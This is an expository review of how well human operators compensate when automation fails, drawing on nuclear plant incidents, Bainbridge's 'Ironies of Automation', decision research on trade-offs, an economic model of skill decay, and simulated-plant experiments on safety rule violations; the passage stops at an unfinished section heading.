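# Operator skill and automation failure in emergencies

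## What operators are asked to do when automation fails

Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants run under automatic control for most of their working hours, but people still staff them. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the National Research Council defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of a job that a human operator used to do. An operator, such as a pilot or control-room worker, runs or supervises a technical system and must step in when it fails. Designers, regulators and the public count on that person as a last safeguard. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked for decades how far operators' skill can make up for the failure of the machinery. The question matters more now that lawmakers are writing rules that put people in charge of artificial intelligence (AI).

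On 17 June 2016, operators at Grand Gulf, a nuclear power station in Mississippi, were running a routine test at about 65 per cent power. They closed one of the valves that can shut off steam to the turbine. An automatic controller should then have opened the valves on the other steam pipes wider to take up the flow, but it moved them to the wrong positions, and did so again when the operators reopened the first valve. Reactor pressure and power rose when the controller closed the valves too far and fell when it opened them too far, so power swung between 63 and 76 per cent. The operators could have shut the reactor down and lost its output, but they kept it running while colleagues looked for a fault that nobody yet understood. Forty minutes later, a separate protection system detected the swings and shut the reactor down.

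*Grand Gulf* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the episode using the findings of an inspection team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The inspectors found that a long-standing safety criterion required immediate shutdown once power swung by 10 per cent or more, and that the operators did not realise their reactor had passed that threshold. The fuel was not damaged.

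Such episodes are common. Feedwater control (the supply of water to the boiler) and turbine control have long been among the top causes of unplanned outages in the nuclear industry, according to Thomas, Whaley and Federico in *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control*. On 14 September 2025, a turbine control system malfunctioned at Comanche Peak in Texas, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand, meaning they shut it down at once. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 14, 2025* (2025) describes the event in a few lines.

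### From controlling to supervising

Before automation, operators controlled equipment by hand. According to the NRC, an operator in the control room regulated the water level in a steam generator, the vessel in which heat from the reactor turns water into steam, by watching the level and adjusting a feedwater valve. The level was hard to control at low power, and the automatic system did not anticipate changes there, so most operators preferred to work the valve themselves until the turbine was connected to the grid, then switch to automatic. If steam flow and water flow did not match at the switch, the reactor shut down automatically.

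After the switch, the operator has a different job. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description, in which the supervisor must be able to command the system, monitor whether it performs as required, and identify and correct behaviour that departs from the specification. Engineers call this a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) applies the phrase to drivers, pilots and firefighters, who increasingly monitor automated tasks they once performed themselves.

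How much control the supervisor has depends on the design. The National Research Council set out a ten-level scale for automating decisions. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level five, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level ten, it acts without regard to the person. The council advised designers to use the lower levels for tasks with uncertain or risky consequences.

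In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue that operators are needed at least for the cases that designers failed to foresee. This makes the job awkward, because operators must take over in the situations that engineers did not anticipate. The need does not arise everywhere. Van Paassen and colleagues consider digital controllers for aircraft engines so reliable that pilots could not make flight safer by controlling the engines directly. Designers can also list nearly everything that may happen to a lift, because it runs in a closed shaft and stops at a fixed number of floors. They cannot do the same for street traffic or weather.

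### Elementary and systemic failures

If a controller that keeps the water level in a tank steady loses power, the inlet valve it adjusts may stop moving. This is an elementary failure, in which the automation stops or gives wrong output because of a fault in its hardware, software or power.

Now suppose that the controller works but the gauge in the tank has stuck at "full". The controller closes the valve, and the tank runs dry. This is a systemic failure, in which the automation runs as built but still does harm, either because a sensor feeds it bad data or because the automation is operating outside its limits.

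The two terms come from a 2023 article by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) also counts as systemic failures automatic systems that work against one another and automation that hides a broken component from the people in charge. Its main example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the automation worked as designed on unreliable input. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* endorses the term and argues for going further. Cooke sees the automation as one part of a larger system of people and machines, so she thinks it makes little sense to study one operator facing one device.

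A failed controller and a failed sensor look different to the operator. If the controller fails, a valve does not move, and a competent operator can take over. If a gauge sticks while the controller still works, the display looks normal, and the operator may be relying on the same false reading as the controller. The National Research Council pointed out that an abrupt failure gives the operator little time to prepare but is easy to notice, while a gradual one, such as a radar slowly losing resolution, may go unnoticed. Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because the operator cannot easily confirm a diagnosis.

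Some failures are hard to classify. In April 2018 operators at the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina were shutting down a reactor when its power stuck at 24 per cent. According to Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 269/2018-001* (2018), the control system was sending the feedwater valves the correct signal to close fully, but the converters that turn this electrical signal into air pressure had failed. A converter is arguably not part of the automation itself. Van Paassen and colleagues acknowledge this objection but set it aside, because to an operator any loss of the function is a failure of the automation. They class a broken sensor or actuator as a basic failure, close to the elementary kind. Skraaning classes a faulty sensor that misleads the automation as a systemic failure, and the example of the tank with the stuck gauge follows his usage.

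### The parts of expertise

The word "skill" covers at least five abilities that the operator needs, and a person can have one without the others.

The most visible task is manual control, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude or keeping the water in a boiler at the right level by hand. This takes practice because machinery often responds in misleading ways. For example, adding cold water to a steam generator can make the level drop before it rises, and a novice who reacts to the drop will add too much.

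Operators also need to know how the system behaves, which is separate from manual skill. At Grand Gulf, three months after the power swings, an operator opened a large valve, saw water pouring into the reactor vessel, and pressed CLOSE twice. The valve did not respond because it always finished its travel before reversing, unless someone first pressed STOP. The operator acted quickly enough but did not know this, since no procedure mentioned using the STOP button this way and simulator training had never covered it. About 24,000 gallons entered the vessel.

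Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, means knowing the current state of a system (perception), what that state means (comprehension) and what will happen next (projection). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts this definition and treats awareness of an AI system's status and likely behaviour as critical to overseeing it. Unlike knowledge of how a system works, situation awareness goes out of date as the system changes. In September 2016 the Grand Gulf staff relied on a backup cooling system and certified on paper every day for two weeks that it was available. The valves that supplied its cooling water had been closed since August, and nobody had gone to check them. The staff knew how the system worked but were wrong about its state. Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is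 happening and what will happen next.

Operators also need to know the procedures, which includes recognising when the conditions for one are met. In the June episode, the operators had a criterion that fitted their case exactly but did not see that it applied.

The fifth ability is judging what to give up. An operator makes what researchers call a sacrifice decision when they give up one goal, such as output or equipment, to protect a more important one.

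These abilities also combine. Van Paassen and colleagues use the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised movement (skill), matching familiar signs to known actions (rule) and reasoning from an understanding of the system (knowledge). In their example, a sensor indicates a stall from the start of a flight while the aircraft accelerates and climbs normally. A program that checks the reading against a threshold will treat the stall as real, but a person who knows how aircraft fly will conclude that the sensor is broken. That inference requires both system knowledge and situation awareness, but no manual dexterity.

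The same division applies to AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer may need expertise in the task the system performs. Its example is that physicians with long experience of diagnosing a disease are better placed to notice a diagnostic system's errors.

### Three trade-offs

An operator with all of this may still face a choice that skill does not settle. *Goal Conflicts*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes people who must make trade-offs between conflicting goals, and between the risks of different errors, under uncertainty and time pressure. Three such trade-offs recur in emergencies.

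One tradeoff operators face is between safety and production. While Grand Gulf kept running, it produced electricity, but an unexplained fault was still acting on its reactor. Woods and Cook (1999), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, hold that all real-world work requires trading risk against other goals. The choice is hard because the cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate, while the accident it prevented is never recorded. Engineering alone cannot determine the right balance. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls the question of how much risk is acceptable "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, because science can inform the answer but cannot supply it.

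Operators may also have to choose between acting quickly and diagnosing the fault first. Power Magazine's *Severe Modulation in Feedwater-Control Valves Reveals Need for Periodic Calibration* describes a gas-fired plant where two control valves began to swing violently, until a loud boom nearly shook the pipework out of its rack. The operator hit the shutdown switch and then called maintenance. At Oconee, the operators tried to find the fault first, and tripped the reactor only when it was clear that neither automatic nor manual control would reduce power. Either order can be right. Operators who act at once may be responding to a false alarm or working on the wrong component, while those who diagnose first may run out of time as the fault worsens. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel calls this general pattern the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and argues that the same habit of adjusting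 one's work leads to both successes and failures.

The last conflict is between following the procedure and departing from it. Procedures are written by people who had time to think, and the June criterion at Grand Gulf was a good one. But a procedure is usually written with a particular failure in mind. When several functions depend on one sensor, a single fault can set off a string of alarms, each with its own checklist. Van Paassen and colleagues describe pilots who must then decide which checklist comes first, a decision that no checklist covers. Sometimes the useful action, such as pressing the STOP button, is in no procedure. A departure that works may be seen as good airmanship, while one that fails looks like a rule violation, even though the operator knew the same things in both cases.

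### What it would mean to offset a failure

To say that a skilled operator offsets a failure of automation can mean three things, and studies differ in which of them they test.

In the strictest sense, a person offsets an automation failure only by doing as well as the working automation did. An experimenter compares performance before and after the failure, perhaps in metres of deviation from a flight path. By this standard, a pilot who lands safely but flies less precisely than the autopilot has not offset the failure.

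A more modest meaning is that the operator does better than no operator would. Judging this requires a comparison with what would have happened without an operator, which accounts of real events seldom provide. The June episode at Grand Gulf ended without damage, but the protection system stopped the reactor, and it would presumably have done so with no one in the control room.

The third meaning is that the operator does enough to avoid disaster, whatever the loss of precision or output. Here the National Research Council offers something close to a formula. Let the time required be the time a controller needs to notice the failure, work out a response and restore safe separation between aircraft, and let the time available be the time until separation is lost. Safety depends on the margin:

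margin = time available − time required

A positive margin means the person can still prevent the safety breach, the moment when the system leaves its safe limits. If the margin is negative, even a faultless response comes too late. The council warned that using the median response time in the formula can lead to very different conclusions from using the slowest, so a margin that is long enough for a typical controller may be too short for a slow one.

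An operator can pass one of these tests while failing another. A pilot who flies roughly by hand but lands safely performs worse than the autopilot, does better than no pilot at all, and avoids disaster. A finding that operators "coped" or "did worse" therefore means little unless we know what the researcher compared them with.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a person who monitors a machine may lose the ability to take over from it, and can predict the conditions under which this happens, but it cannot be used to determine how much of that ability operators in a given control room have lost.

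Researchers use experiments to measure the size of an effect. In a simulated plant that runs on an ordinary computer, they can make safe choices reduce participants' scores or earnings, give everyone the same failure, and trace differences in behaviour to their cause. However, the participants are often students, who risk losing only points or a little money. Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica that behaves like the whole control room or cockpit, have real training, but they are few and know that the session will include an emergency. Norway's Halden Project, where Skraaning works, ran full-scope experiments for years, then built a compact laboratory that tests operators one at a time to study systemic failures closely.

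Engineers also estimate the probability of human error and combine it with equipment failure rates. The National Research Council urged extreme caution with the resulting figures because error depends so heavily on fatigue, stress and experience. It saw more value in using the method to test how sensitive a plant's safety is to human error. One team of nuclear analysts assumed an error rate, raised and lowered it, and observed where the change affected the plant's safety. This can show where an operator's skill matters even when no one knows how skilled the operators are.

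Accident investigations reconstruct, minute by minute, how people acted in real danger, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. But investigators mostly study events that ended badly, and they know the outcome when they begin. Everyday operating records cover far more events, including ones that ended well, in far less detail. The notice from Comanche Peak, for example, gives the time, the faulty system and the trip, but not what the operators saw on their panels or whether they considered waiting. These records also leave out events below the reporting threshold, so an operator who notices a drifting valve and corrects it may leave no entry.

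## What theory says about taking over and about choosing what to give up

Most theory about taking over from a machine goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. It argued that designers who try to remove the unreliable human end up depending on that human more. They automate every task they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, usually watching the machinery and taking over when it goes wrong. In a 2017 tribute that borrows the paper's title, the retired accident investigator Barry Strauch found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016.

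### What fades in a person who only watches

Bainbridge began with manual control. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices overshoot in one direction and then the other. The difference is in the size and timing of each adjustment. People lose that precision without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again.

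Operators normally take over because something is wrong with the process, so the job also calls for more skill than usual. A novice has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsiness. Their corrections then add to the workload.

Strauch found this sequence in a cruise ship accident. The captain and the second-in-command had engaged an automatic navigation system with settings that did not suit the sea conditions. When alarms warned that the ship had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit, and soon left the bridge to the second mate. He saw turns he could not explain, switched to manual steering, and swung the ship more and more widely until it leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people. It fits the prediction closely, but the mate did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, so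 it is unclear how much of the trouble came from poor steering.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, and they need it to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge gave the example of how much people forget of a school subject they haven't thought about since the exam. People also build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons without practice teach little that lasts. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. If so, a plant's good record just after automation is a poor guide to how its operators will cope twenty years later.

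A person who only monitors also lacks a running picture of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage and which is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. An operator at the controls keeps in mind predictions and decisions drawn from the readings, rather than the raw readings themselves. For instance, they remember that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that a certain valve will then need opening. This picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly acts on minimal information until they have had time to check and think. In the National Research Council's formula, rebuilding the picture adds to the time required and so reduces the margin.

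Practice can restore manual skill and knowledge, but it cannot give operators a current mental picture of the process, which even well-trained operators lose soon after they stop controlling it.

Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots in an aircraft emergency reported more planning when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had attention to spare. Her argument therefore applies mainly to failures of the automation itself. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors*, found the same concern in later research, that people come to rely on automation that works, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle to react when the automation fails. The review summarizes other researchers' reports and does not measure how large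 the losses are.

### Checking a machine that decides faster

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare events, and someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Employers have long tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

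Bainbridge concluded that even an alert operator cannot check that an automatic controller is doing its job properly. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than a person. If they can write the decision down as rules, a computer will apply them faster than a person could, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so nobody can check each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, the operator has little basis for overruling it. She noted that designers could make the computer decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, but they would sometimes have to give up a more efficient method.

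The conclusion is probably too strong. Judging a result can be easier than producing it. For example, an operator who can't calculate the best valve setting can still see that a tank is about to overflow.

That only works while the trouble is visible, and Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide it. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady until it can correct no further. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and stopped flying the aircraft, which then went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots recovered and landed, but they had to recognise the problem and regain control at the same time. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to fail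 obviously.

### How much time the operator has

Bainbridge argues that who should respond to a failure depends on how much it costs to stop the process and how long the process can wait for a response. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically, and the operator's understanding of it hardly matters.

An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable when something fails, and a large plant may be too complex or costly to shut down at every fault. If a failure can cause damage within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs to build, because even an operator who knew the current state of the process could not act in time. Bainbridge held that a process should not be built if engineers cannot make a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

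When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time with overlearned responses, which are actions practised until they take almost no thought. For example, a pilot who sets a safe pitch and power then has time to look for the fault. These responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the trainers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that they have covered every category. If a response needs more separate actions than a person can make in the time available, the machinery should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

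When the process can be left for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening before acting by hand. The rule has no exact boundaries between these cases. In a systemic failure, the operator's useful time also starts only when they notice a problem, which may be long after the fault began.

Operators can misdiagnose a failure even when they have time to think. In 2010 an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch recounts that the operators mistook the alarms for signs of a column separation, a gap in the liquid that can form where a pipeline crosses hills. The remedy for a separation is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break. They kept to their diagnosis for over 17 hours, until an employee at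 the site told them about the leak. More than 800,000 gallons escaped. The operators had called in their supervisors, who agreed with the mistaken diagnosis. Bainbridge had also warned that supervisors who have not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either.

### Training for events that hardly ever happen

The simplest way to maintain the skills is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is not possible, Bainbridge said that they must have simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach some kinds of fault-finding, if the operator can recognise the fault from steady readings and has time to wait for them to settle. If the fault shows only in how the readings change, the simulator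 must show those changes.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. But trainers can use known faults that are unfamiliar to the trainee to teach general strategies for working from whatever information is available. Written procedures are not enough either, because operators are there partly to deal with what the procedures leave out. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

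Operators who rarely have to step in get almost no practice during ordinary work, unlike those at a plant with frequent alarms, so their employer has to pay for that practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Some operators seem to have understood the problem. At one automated plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever managers were not there.

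Automation can also hide weak skills that an operator had before using it. Strauch describes the captain of a commuter aircraft that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed the flight tests for both first officer and captain before passing each at the second attempt. He habitually used the autopilot for instrument approaches, and because it flew the path accurately, his routine flights had given little sign of his weak skills. On that aircraft, though, the pilot had to control the speed. In cloud and light snow, he watched the path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

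### How people choose under pressure

A capable operator who understands the situation must still choose what to do, often with no time to weigh the alternatives. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. In his theory of recognition-primed decisions, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind what to expect next, which signs matter, which goals are realistic and what usually works. The expert imagines carrying out the usual action and does it if they foresee no problem. Otherwise they adjust it or move on to the next action that comes to mind. They take the first option they expect to work and do not search for the best.

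Klein's best-known example is a lieutenant who led a hose crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than he expected, and the fire was oddly quiet. He could not explain any of this, so he gave up the attack and ordered the crew out to protect them. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been burning in the basement beneath them.

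In Klein's theory, the quality of a fast decision depends on the cases a person has seen, and an operator who has mostly watched normal running has seen few. The theory also explains confident mistakes, such as when the staff in Edmonton thought they recognised a column separation and responded accordingly. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes a habit that guards against such mistakes. Skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for the problem of the day, the unsettled part of the picture, and pursue small discrepancies that usually turn out to be unimportant. Less skilled forecasters do not set aside time for this.

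Pursuing discrepancies takes time, so it falls under Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which arises in routine work as well as in emergencies. On a quiet night, an air traffic controller can listen to every word as a pilot reads back an instruction. With ten aircraft calling, the controller may listen for the part most likely to be wrong while planning the next call. This nearly always works, and the controller could not handle the traffic otherwise, but occasionally the mistake is in the part they did not hear.

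The right balance also depends on the setting. Protocolized's *One Tension to Rule Them All* contrasts washing up at a campsite, where a little leftover oatmeal does no harm, with washing up in a food factory. One shortcut Hollnagel lists is skipping a check because somebody else will do it later. A good automatic checker makes this shortcut reasonable almost every time.

### Which goal gives way

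Woods explains what people give up under pressure by separating acute goals, such as meeting today's schedule, from chronic goals, such as safety, which always matter but are seldom urgent. As pressure on the acute goals rises, people working hard to cope drop tasks that serve the chronic ones. Safety margins shrink, and the signs of new risk are faint and scattered across teams. He sees this pattern in the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which followed years of NASA managers pushing for "faster, better, cheaper" work.

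In what Woods calls a sacrifice decision, someone reverses the pattern by temporarily giving up output or time because the system is coming too close to its limits. Woods sees a paradox in this, because "safety investments are most important when least affordable". A control room is busiest, and a delay most expensive, when slowing down would do the most good. He therefore wants large organisations to have a safety group with its own budget and the authority to question senior managers.

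Others use the term for a choice in either direction. *Success and sacrificing decisions in the field*, published by the International Association of Wildland Fire, describes a road crew whose traffic control was more than two hours late. The crew had to get to the next site, so they asked their boss whether they could run across the road and pull off some tape, and he agreed. It was daylight and the cars were still 100 yards away. They sacrificed safety to save time, the opposite of what Woods recommends.

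This ambiguity underlies a disagreement that Wears, Schubert and Hunte describe without taking sides. For Woods and his colleagues, being willing to give up a lower goal for a higher one is an essential part of resilience, a system's capacity to cope with surprises. Hollnagel replies that trade-offs are so common in complex work that they cannot distinguish resilient performance from other performance. He is right that an investigator learns nothing merely from finding a trade-off, since the fire lieutenant and the road crew both made one. Woods can answer that he means only giving up a lower goal for a higher one, and the direction of the choice does separate those two cases. The direction is less helpful when the operator does not know how close the limit is, as at Grand Gulf, and so may not realise there is anything to protect.

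Decisions made well above the operator often shape the choice of what to give up. The Canada Energy Regulator describes a case in which senior managers made their own trade-off by tying bonuses to production goals, which contributed to someone lower in the organization breaking a rule. An operator who hesitates to shut down a plant may be weighing consequences that someone else attached to the decision.

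*Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011) places such choices among five trade-offs that limit any system of people and machines. One is between optimality and resilience. In an example from *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, an airport that schedules traffic close to its capacity uses its runways well but has little room for disruption. Another applies Hollnagel's trade-off to plans. A short emergency procedure is quick to use but leaves out unusual cases, while one that covered every case would be too long to read in an emergency.

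Hoffman and Woods also hold that every point of view reveals some things and hides others, so people must divide their effort between using the view they have and looking for another. The Edmonton staff kept one explanation for 17 hours, until a person at the site replaced it. Hoffman and Woods also list the conflict between acute and chronic goals, which a manager faces when deciding whether to cancel a simulator session to cover a busy shift. The remaining trade-off is between having a few people act and distributing action among many. A shift supervisor who approves every step keeps the response coherent but slows it down, while field staff who act on their own are quicker but may open a valve that a colleague has just closed.

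For operators, these concepts mainly imply that skill can improve a choice between goals but cannot remove the need to choose. They are not measurements, and they do not determine the right balance for a particular plant.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Bainbridge explained why people get worse without practice, but even a sensible employer who knows this may not pay for the practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why. In the model, an organisation's staff look for one kind of error, such as a fault in a software change, with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes goes out of service. Each period, the organisation decides how much routine checking to leave to its staff as practice and how much training to buy. Staff lose 15 per cent of their skill per period. The organisation foresees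 this loss and bears the full cost of every error that gets through. Gan and Gan chose the model's numbers for illustration, and the results are not measurements of any workplace.

The model adds up the evidence available about each piece of work. Even untrained people contribute 0.25 units. Staff skill adds to this, and so does the checker, which contributes 2.25 units if it is weak, 16 if it is strong and nothing while it is out of service. If the organisation keeps false alarms at 5 per cent, the chance of catching an error is

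detection = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets, and 1.645 is the cut-off that produces 5 per cent false alarms.

After a long period without outages, the organisation with the weak checker has 5.12 units of skill. Its staff and checker together have 7.62 units of evidence, the square root of which is 2.76, and catch 86.8 per cent of errors. When the checker fails, 5.37 units of evidence remain and the staff catch 75.0 per cent. The organisation with the strong checker has 0.48 units of skill. It catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but when the checker first fails, 0.73 units of evidence remain and the staff catch 21.5 per cent. Untrained people would catch 12.6 per cent.

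| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Staff skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The incentive to practise falls because extra skill adds less when the checker is good. Suppose staff have 1 unit of skill and the organisation is considering adding another. With the weak checker working, the formula gives a rise in detection from 58.9 to 68.3 per cent, or 9.4 points. With the strong checker working, detection is already 99.4 per cent and the extra unit adds only 0.2 points. During an outage it would add 14.3 points in either organisation, but in the model a working checker has only a 3 per cent chance of being out of service in the next period. Weighted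 by those odds, the extra unit is worth about 9.5 points next period beside the weak checker and 0.6 beside the strong one. The full model looks further ahead, since skill lasts and outages tend to continue, but the extra unit is still worth more beside the weak checker. Practice costs as much as before, so the organisation with the strong checker stops paying for most of it and keeps only a little training, because the first units are cheaper.

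Over the long run, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent with the weak one. During outages it does worse, missing 41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent, even though nobody in the model is careless. Most of the harm comes at the start of an outage, because the organisation begins rebuilding skill at once. Detection rises from 21.5 per cent to 36.2 per cent after one period and 62.6 per cent after five. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors has even less reason to keep its staff in practice. With the middling checker, one that bears 30 per cent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46.

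The result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. If a tool supplies information that only an expert can interpret, a better tool can make expertise more valuable. In the model, skill and the checker can reinforce each other when detection is poor and the organisation allows a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3 per cent. Gan and Gan also assume that staff contribute while the checker is working. If people mattered only during outages, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill.

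The model also leaves out situation awareness, so it covers only part of what Bainbridge described. An operator who must rebuild a picture of the process and also detect errors would probably do worse at the start of an outage than these figures suggest. Experimenters have found a similar pattern, called the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. Gan and Gan cite colonoscopy records in which doctors found less without AI help after it had become routine. Neither finding isolates the effect of the incentive in the model.

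An organisation with weak staff can still catch more errors by giving up some output. If it accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work during an outage instead of 5 per cent, staff with 0.48 units of skill catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent, but they hold up four times as much sound work. Suspending the service until the checker returns is the extreme case. These are sacrifice decisions in Woods's sense, and in the model they make up for some of the missing skill.

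### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training that starts when the checker fails cannot improve decisions made before it takes effect, so Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start of an outage. In their example, which uses rounder numbers than the one above, staff need a skill of 1 to meet the required standard and lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training has no effect until four periods after the outage begins.

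The answer depends on the timing. Call the period in which the checker fails period 0. Staff must make the decisions in periods 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the skill they already have, and the new training counts from period 4. That makes four decisions, but only three losses of skill between the earliest and the latest. If the staff start with skill K, they have K, then 0.9K, then 0.81K, then 0.729K. They must still have at least 1 in period 3, so

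0.9³ × K ≥ 1, which gives K ≥ 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

Staff who start with exactly 1 meet the standard on the day of the failure and miss it in the next period. Counting four losses gives 1.524, which is correct only if training takes one period longer. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the organisation needs to start with 1/q^(L−1) times the required skill. With the 15 per cent loss from the earlier example, that is about 1.63 times.

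Trainees already in training reduce the starting skill needed. If a group worth 0.1 units joins in period 3, 1.235 is enough. A larger group joining then would not reduce it further, because the existing staff must meet the standard in period 2 without them. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage restores skill quickly enough to count, or if the checker comes back before period 3.

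An organisation that minimises its expected costs may not choose to pay for a reserve of skill. Gan and Gan add a rule to their model that staff must always be able to catch half of all errors unaided. The rule adds no cost with the weak or middling checker, because those organisations already keep enough skill, but it raises costs by about 15 per cent with the strong one. Regulators already require recent practice from pilots and reactor operators, but they measure it in shifts and landings. Under the model, the amount of practice would depend on how many errors people must be able to catch without help, and for how long.

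## Simulated plants in which safety costs money

No company would let researchers tempt its operators into breaking safety rules, so Woods's claim about pressure and safety is hard to test in a working plant. Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, and her colleagues test it in a simulated plant. Their Waste Water Treatment Simulation, or WaTrSim, shows a plant's control panel on a computer screen. The plant separates a mixture of solvent and water, and participants have to start it up repeatedly.

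The fast start-up procedure has 10 steps and fills a mixing tank through two valves at once, which can produce an explosive gas. The safe procedure has 13 steps. The operator uncouples the valves, fills the tank to 200 litres through one of them and only then opens the other. *When the Tension Is Rising* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2021) gives the output of a two-minute start-up as 199 litres with the fast procedure and 147 with the safe one. Participants who are paid by output therefore earn less each time they use the safe procedure.

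Start-up is also dangerous in real plants. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, cite an alert that the US Chemical Safety Board issued in August 2017, when plants were restarting after Hurricane Harvey. The Board asked for special care, partly because staff run many automatic systems by hand during start-up.

Choosing the safe procedure is a sacrifice decision in Woods's sense, but it is easy to understand because participants know which procedure is dangerous and what the safe one will cost them.

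### Losses, gains and the odds of an explosion

*Communicating production outcomes as gains or losses, operator skill and their effects* (Kluge, Badura and Rietz, 2013) describes an early experiment in which 118 people acted as production supervisors. Some saw their output as a gain relative to the production goal and others as a loss. The researchers told participants that the shortcut carried a 5, 20 or 35 per cent risk of an explosion. The researchers expected the display to matter because of prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

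People who saw losses broke the safety rule more often. The stated risk of an explosion made no significant difference, though the highest figure was seven times the lowest. With about 40 people at each level, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have paid little attention to the odds of an explosion that could not hurt anyone. People who knew the safe procedure better were more likely to follow it.

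Later experiments give mixed support to the finding about losses. Von der Heyde's (2015) dissertation from Kluge's group, *Understanding the determinants of safety-related rule violations*, found no significant effect of the display in one experiment and more violations under losses in another. The experiment without an effect also varied what an explosion would put at risk, which made no difference either. Brandhorst and Kluge report that losses increased violations in a further experiment, on the timing of audits, but they found no overall effect in either of their own two 2021 experiments, one of which was the largest of all. The evidence that redesigning the production display would improve safety is therefore weak.

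### What breaking the rule pays

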